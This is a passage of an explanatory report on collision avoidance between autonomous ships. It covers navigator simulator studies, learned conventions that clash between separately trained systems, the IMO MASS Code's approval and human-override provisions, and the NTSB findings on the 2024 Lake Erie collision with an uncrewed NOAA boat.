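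Participants in the simulator tended to pass closer to crewed ships than to uncrewed or unidentified ones, and to take more time before passing uncrewed or unidentified ships. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and participants who trusted autonomous ships more did not act differently from the rest. Behavior varied most among the less trained participants.

Giving an autonomous ship a wider berth does no harm when the crewed vessel has to give way. When the crewed vessel has to stand on, it may amount to an early turn that the autonomous ship does not expect. The wider berth also complicates software design, because a program that learns crews' habits from AIS records learns only how they treat other crewed ships.

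*Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, by Baldvinsson, describes a simulator study in which seven experienced navigators met a vessel that departed from the usual norms at close range. All seven judged that it was breaking the rules, and most had little trust in it. The participants discussed autonomous ships only hypothetically, so the study concerns reactions to strange behaviour rather than to software. Still, navigators might also think an autonomous ship was breaking the rules if it acted lawfully but unusually.

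### Recent trials

Several trials in 2025 and 2026 connected autonomous ships with outside systems or people. *Project Tests Interoperability Between Uncrewed & Conventional Maritime Platforms* (James, 2025) reports that the company Marine AI and a British defence agency began trials near Plymouth and Portsmouth to help uncrewed vessels communicate with crewed ships in natural language. According to Port Technology's *NYK, MPA test autonomous vessel integration systems* (2026), a trial in April 2026 tested how the autonomous navigation system on the car carrier *Elder Leader* works with the port of Singapore. *Bridging simulation and expert insight* (2026), presented at the Advanced Maritime Technology Conference in June, describes an evaluation of an autonomous navigation system in a full-mission simulator of the Singapore Strait.

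None of these trials was designed to have boats running different makers' collision-avoidance systems meet on the water. The Delft boats that met twenty times without a collision all ran the planner of Trevisan and colleagues. Paine and colleagues tested one method on three different boats. A company or navy may have run a trial with different makers' systems without publishing it.

### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

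Researchers in multi-agent learning have studied the same difficulty in games, where it is easy to pair agents that have not trained together. Agents usually learn by self-play, training with one another for a shared reward. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), this often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

The worked encounter shows how such a convention forms. A reward based only on distance is the same whether both ships turn 30 degrees to port or both turn 30 degrees to starboard. If by chance both turn to port slightly more often early in training, each learns that turning to port earns a higher reward. After that, a ship that turns to starboard while the other turns to port causes a collision, so both keep turning to port.

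In *OvercookedV2* (2025), agents cooperate in a simulated kitchen. Those trained together learned to signal each other, for example by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When they were paired with strangers, the signal meant nothing, and they stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) measures the problem by cross-play. The researchers train several teams separately, then swap the partners and compare the scores. Agents with larger, more complicated networks developed more varied strategies and did worse with strangers. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix,

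Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where J is the average score when the policy π of agent i plays with the policy of agent j. The diagonal holds the scores of the original partners, and the rest shows which conventions are compatible. For example, suppose that three of five pairs of ships learned to turn to starboard and two learned to turn to port. Each original pair passes at 2,120 m. But of the 20 ways to combine a ship from one pair with a ship from another, 12 end in a collision, and the average CPA falls to about 850 m.

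The collision regulations settle the direction of the turn, but ships can also learn different timing. Two invented pairs of ships both follow the rules. In pair A, the northbound ship gives way after 150 seconds, and the westbound ship has learned to wait. In pair B, the northbound ship gives way at once, and the westbound ship has learned to halve its speed if it detects no turn within 60 seconds, on the view that Rule 17 then lets it act. Every turn is 30 degrees to starboard, and the table gives the CPA for each combination of northbound and westbound ships.

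| | Westbound ship from pair A | Westbound ship from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound ship from pair A | 550 m | 140 m |
| Northbound ship from pair B | 1,100 m | 1,100 m |

The 140 m result comes from the earlier clash between slowing down and passing behind, made worse by the delay. Neither pair would meet this case in training. An average would also hide it, because the two mixed combinations average 620 m, which looks acceptable. A tester therefore has to report the worst combination as well.

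No published maritime study appears to have paired separately trained ships in this way. Waltz and Okhrin placed ships in a ring, but all of them ran copies of one policy. Krasowski and colleagues placed their rule-following ships among vessels that did not react, so their test could not show whether two conventions agree. In *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the ships train together and learn their own way of communicating, so a newcomer would not share their habits or understand their messages. The closest maritime equivalent of cross-play is the mixed Lighthouse runs, which used two hand-written programs.

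### Larger and earlier manoeuvres

Even without agreement between makers, a designer can reduce the danger by making the give-way vessel turn further. Weber and colleagues criticise AIM because its turns are often too small for the other ship to recognise. They want the give-way vessel to turn until it points behind the other vessel, as SHIPMAN does. At night, the stand-on vessel would then see a different sidelight.

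In the worked encounter, the other vessel lies 45 degrees off the starboard bow, so a 30-degree turn does not meet this standard, but a 50-degree turn does. The table compares the two turns when the westbound vessel acts at the same moment.

| Westbound vessel | CPA if northbound ship turns 30 degrees | CPA if northbound ship turns 50 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its course | 1,100 m | 1,790 m |
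| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 2,120 m | 2,730 m |
| Halves its speed | 300 m | 1,320 m |
| Turns 30 degrees to port | 0 | 740 m |

The larger turn leaves room for mistakes by the other ship, including the port turn that would otherwise cause a collision. It also increases the passing distance in the worst combination of pairs A and B from 140 m to about 450 m. Acting early helps too, as pair B's northbound ship does so and passes both partners at 1,100 m.

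Large turns need sea room, which at least one ship lacked in each of the three Lighthouse coastal scenarios. A ship may also swing past its intended heading after a large turn, and another ship's software can mistake this for a new manoeuvre. Weber and colleagues suggest that autonomous ships might have to avoid acting while another vessel is turning faster than some set rate. Large turns by the give-way vessel also do not stop the stand-on vessel from acting first.

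### Standard thresholds and published settings

The makers need a common standard to prevent that. MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) proposes a new annex to the regulations with numerical thresholds for detecting and keeping clear of other vessels, and fixed decision points for manoeuvres. Weber and colleagues also call for universally accepted standards, but they warn that fixed values will not suit every situation, as do many of the officers in Hannaford and colleagues' survey. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of AIS data from Norwegian waters, in which ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point of approach and passed about 1.2 km apart, though both the timing and the distance varied widely.

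A standard could fix the order of actions and let each maker choose the exact distance. It could require the give-way vessel to act by a certain TCPA, and forbid the stand-on vessel from acting until a lower TCPA unless a collision is imminent. Both limits would have to use the same unit. In the example of pairs A and B, the northbound ship would have to turn before the westbound ship was allowed to slow down. The standard would also address the most consistent fault in the Lighthouse simulations, stand-on vessels manoeuvring too early.

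Publishing each maker's settings would be a weaker measure. Another ship would have to know which software it was facing, and the special lights and AIS label that MarineLink proposes would show only that the vessel is autonomous. Even knowing all the settings might not help much. Weber and colleagues knew AIM's TCPA setting in every run, but its suggestions still surprised them.

Predictable ships are also easier to exploit. *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (2024) warns that malicious actors could use their knowledge of how autonomous vessels respond to divert or hijack whole fleets. A small boat could repeatedly approach a ship from starboard to make it give way. This risk is a reason to ensure that a human operator can intervene, but a weak reason for secrecy, because anyone can learn how a ship responds by watching it.

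### Training and testing with varied partners

Ships that learn can practise with partners unlike themselves. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that a single partner was enough if the agents trained across many different environments. The agents learned general habits of cooperation that carried over to new partners and tasks. For ships, this would mean varying the waters, ship types and traffic in training.

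Removing conventions altogether would be a mistake at sea. Some methods train an agent with mirrored versions of itself so that it cannot rely on arbitrary choices, but *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that such agents fail with partners that follow a convention. A ship trained to treat port and starboard as interchangeable would discard a rule that every officer knows.

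Agents coordinate better with unfamiliar partners when they are given a written convention. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), large language models wrote their strategies as program code and improved them by self-play. The agents achieved the best results so far on OvercookedV2, a cooperative cooking game. In the card game Hanabi, they received a plain-language description of the conventions that human players use, and then outperformed earlier methods when playing with an unfamiliar bot. The collision regulations are also a written convention, though they are vaguer than the Hanabi conventions.

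Designers can also make autonomous ships imitate crews. The Delft thesis *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency* extracts the preferences of crewed vessels from AIS data, so that an autonomous ship manoeuvres as officers expect. Weber and colleagues caution that AIS records omit the weather, the planned route and any radio conversation, and that common practice may break the rules.

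Whichever remedy makers choose, a neutral institute could check it by cross-play, running each maker's software against every other maker's without seeing the code. Five systems give 25 pairings for each two-ship encounter and 125 combinations for each three-ship encounter, which a simulator can run quickly. If a maker updated its software, the institute would have to rerun every combination that includes it.

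## What do regulators require, and what have real collisions shown?

Under the MASS Code, a government judges whether each ship is individually as safe as a conventional one. The Code does not require makers to test their collision-avoidance software against one another's. The US investigation of a 2024 collision on Lake Erie, published in October 2026, concerned an uncrewed boat that could not avoid other vessels by itself.

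### A voluntary code for now

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. Governments choose whether to apply it. It uses "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall", but the drafters worded it so that IMO could make it mandatory later.

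The Code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). The Code applies only where the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable.

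The Code applies to each function separately, so it can cover a ship with a full crew on board. If software steers the ship and people do everything else, the Code applies to the steering.

IMO (2026) has announced these next steps:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The committee's 112th session works on a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code performs |
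| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory code and considers a new SOLAS chapter to give it force |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's report of the May session. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and adds that IMO may adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. IMO could then be setting rules with little data on how these ships operate. One view noted in May was that the quality of the rules should come before the target date.

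The working group did not have time to discuss the framework in May, so the committee left it for December, along with a reporting template and the specifications of a data repository. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea had asked for standardised data collection. If the form covered only accidents, IMO would learn little about ships that misread each other but still passed clear. If the form also recorded the distance and the time to the closest point of approach at which each ship acted, IMO could see whether different makers' thresholds conflict.

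### The steering rules stay as they are

Hannaford and colleagues report that IMO, in an earlier review of its treaties, concluded that the collision regulations should keep as much of their present content as possible. The Code is consistent with that conclusion, since it contains no new steering rules and requires autonomous ships to comply with the 1972 convention. These ships have no privilege over conventional ships, so a crew that meets an autonomous ship owes it the same duties as any other vessel and can expect the same in return.

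For a ship that avoids collisions autonomously or under remote control, IMO adds three expectations:

- decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within the ship's safe operating limits;
- any avoiding action should rest on an assessment of the risk and of the action needed to avoid it;
- the action should not lead to another situation that poses an intolerable risk to the ship, to other ships or to the marine environment.

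None of these requirements includes a number. "Timely" is as vague as the convention's "early" and "ample time", and the Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so designers still have to choose the thresholds on their own. A flag state could judge each of the two programs in the Lighthouse study timely on its own terms and not notice that their thresholds conflict.

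The third expectation comes closest to covering such clashes. But whether a turn leads to a new danger depends on what the other vessel does next, and the Code does not specify what testers should assume it will do. Under the Code, the navigation system should "project or predict future statuses", and a constant-velocity forecast would arguably satisfy this. The Code's only sentence on interoperability, in the chapter on system design, refers to systems, devices, applications and technologies but not to other ships.

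There is a reasonable case for leaving numerical thresholds out of the Code. The May report notes the view that the Code should not create unintended barriers while technology and operating experience are still developing. Any thresholds adopted in 2026 would have rested largely on simulations and a few trials. In the meantime, however, makers are choosing their own thresholds, and changing them later will mean testing each system again.

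Under the Code, a ship should also have "fallback states", which it enters when it can no longer stay within the conditions it was designed for, such as after losing its radio link. A fallback state should avoid harm to other ships. It might mean stopping, which can be the wrong choice if another ship is close astern. The ship should be able to notify its own crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but that provision does not mention nearby vessels. An officer on another ship may therefore have only the ship's movements, lights or a radio call to rely on.

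### A human master at all times

Every ship under the Code should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. If nobody is on board, the master may work from a remote operations centre on shore. Otherwise, the master should be on board.

Crew and remote operators should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. The override should be immediate, simple to operate and independent of the system it controls. IMO also wants the people responsible to be "always able and prepared to take over".

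Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from an advanced draft that requiring a person to always stand ready seems to contradict the Code's definition of "autonomous", which refers to control without human intervention. Friedman doubts that any function can be completely autonomous in practice under this requirement. The two provisions can be reconciled, since software can decide every turn by itself while someone who is able to stop it keeps watch. Friedman's doubt is stronger as a practical point, because an owner can move the watch ashore, and perhaps make it smaller, but cannot eliminate it.

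A person who takes over mid-encounter also needs time to understand it. Suppose the northbound ship in the worked encounter hands control to a remote operator 300 seconds before the ships would collide, and the operator needs 150 seconds to understand the situation. The required 30-degree turn then gives only half the passing distance of an immediate one. The Code requires "ample time" for the handover. To respect this requirement, a designer would have the system call for help well before its own deadline for acting, or let it begin the lawful turn while the operator catches up.

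An operator may also watch more than one ship. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. Watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep operators attentive, and the Lake Erie collision shows that this provision is necessary.

### How a ship gets approved

Either the flag state or a recognised body acting for it approves the ship. That body is often a classification society such as DNV, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. The applicant must show by argument and evidence that the ship reaches the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, following guidelines that IMO already uses for unconventional designs.

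There are five steps, which may overlap:

1. *Preliminary design.* The applicant describes what the ship will do, where, and under whose control, and makes a first assessment of the risks.
2. *Approval of the preliminary design.* A fuller risk assessment follows, with a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, a list of every departure from existing rules, and a plan for testing.
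3. *Testing.* The applicant carries out the plan and reports the results.
4. *Final approval.* The applicant links each requirement to the evidence for it, and a surveyor inspects the ship.
5. *Operation.* If the ship or its use changes, the applicant repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

The Code recommends simulation or model tests before a full-scale test, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". This is sound because a simulated ship can respond to its rudder quite differently from the real one. During sea tests, the ship can sail on a provisional certificate limited to a stated period and area.

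The test plan should cover high-risk functions, faults, fallback states, and "incorrect and unexpected inputs". A flag state could read the last phrase as including an unfamiliar vessel that behaves oddly, and ask for test encounters with other makers' software, but it is not obliged to. The Code sets no maximum failure rate and no standard encounters that every ship must pass, such as DNV's 55 situations. The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria for each project, so two flag states could approve ships to quite different standards of behaviour in traffic.

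A ship that qualifies receives a safety certificate with an attached record of its autonomous functions, their limits, the fallback states and any authorised departures from the rules. The form has no dedicated entry for when the ship gives way or how far it turns. The record stays with the ship and the centre that operates it, so it does not help an officer on another vessel.

A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it runs. DNV notes that each ship's flag state issues its certificate, so a centre that controls ships under three flags has to satisfy three governments.

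Software changes can require a further survey. The Code lists updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. The list is open-ended but does not mention updates that make the ship give way later or turn less. Such an update can leave the ship's own systems stable while making its past behaviour a less reliable guide for other ships.

Two provisions will help after an accident. All of the software's decisions should be explainable, which will be harder for a neural network that picks headings than for a planner with a readable cost function. The ship should also keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations, including its automated decisions. With such logs from both ships, investigators could establish which rule each program applied. When ships have crews, investigators usually have to infer this from interviews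 and tracks.

### The Lake Erie collision

On 10 August 2024 a 45-foot (14-metre) motor yacht ran over an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was using it to collect water samples, according to Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*. The research vessel, a SeaTrac SP-48 less than 5 metres long, jammed in the yacht's starboard propeller pod. NOAA (2024) reported that the two vessels were towed ashore still joined. One person had a minor injury. The research vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the yacht suffered an estimated $100,000 in damage.

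*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published on 27 October 2026. At the time of the collision, the research vessel was holding its position, a mode in which it steered back to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 m) away. It was not following a route, and it could not assess the traffic around it or decide to move out of the way.

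It was also very hard to notice, with only about a foot (30 cm) of the hull above the water and no way of sounding a warning. The investigators thought it unlikely that the radar or AIS equipment typical of recreational boats in the area would detect it. Software on a larger autonomous ship would face the same difficulty if it relied on similar sensors, and none of the planners described earlier can give way to a vessel that is missing from its list of tracks.

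A remote pilot on shore was monitoring the research vessel, but the Board found the monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions. As an illustration with assumed numbers, consider a pilot who checks the screen once a minute and cannot make out an approaching boat beyond 500 m. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers about 600 m in a minute, so it can come into view and reach the research vessel between two checks.

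The Board concluded that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring together left the research vessel without a proper lookout. Rule 5 requires one, and the US rules for the Great Lakes use the same words as the international convention. The yacht's operator had the same duty, so the research vessel's low profile does not by itself excuse the operator.

Detection and supervision failed on the uncrewed side. The research vessel had no code for giving way or standing on, so the collision is not evidence for or against any method of encoding the rules. Adding such code alone would not have helped, because a program that does not detect other vessels cannot apply the rules to them.

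The collisions of the *Verity* and the *Ever Smart*, both crewed ships, better illustrate the other kind of failure, since they raised questions about how close to pass and which rule applied.

### What the Board recommended

The Board found that no industry-wide standards at the time covered how detectable uncrewed vessels must be in US inland and territorial waters, or how they must avoid collisions. It made six recommendations to three recipients.

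- It asked the U.S. Coast Guard to develop a national framework for detectability, collision avoidance and navigational safety, and to write the standards into federal regulations.
- Three recommendations ask NOAA to change its operating procedures. NOAA should test whether the kinds of traffic that its vessels are likely to meet can detect them, and should match the remote monitoring to each vessel's real level of autonomy, its surroundings and its mode of operation.
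- It urged SeaTrac, the manufacturer, to make the SP-48 easier to see and detect.

The most widely applicable advice is to match the amount of supervision to what the vessel can do in its current mode. A vessel that only holds its position needs someone who watches continuously and can move it in time, while one that avoids traffic by itself may need less supervision. The MASS Code likewise calls for a description of who supervises each function in each mode.

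The Code would not have covered the research vessel, which was far below 500 gross tonnage and in use by a government agency for research. It also contains little about whether others can detect the ship, presumably because a cargo ship of 500 gross tonnage or more is easy to see and already carries AIS. This leaves a gap for small craft, which national authorities such as the Coast Guard have to fill for now. A large autonomous ship could pass the whole approval process and still meet an uncrewed boat that follows no comparable standard and barely shows on radar.
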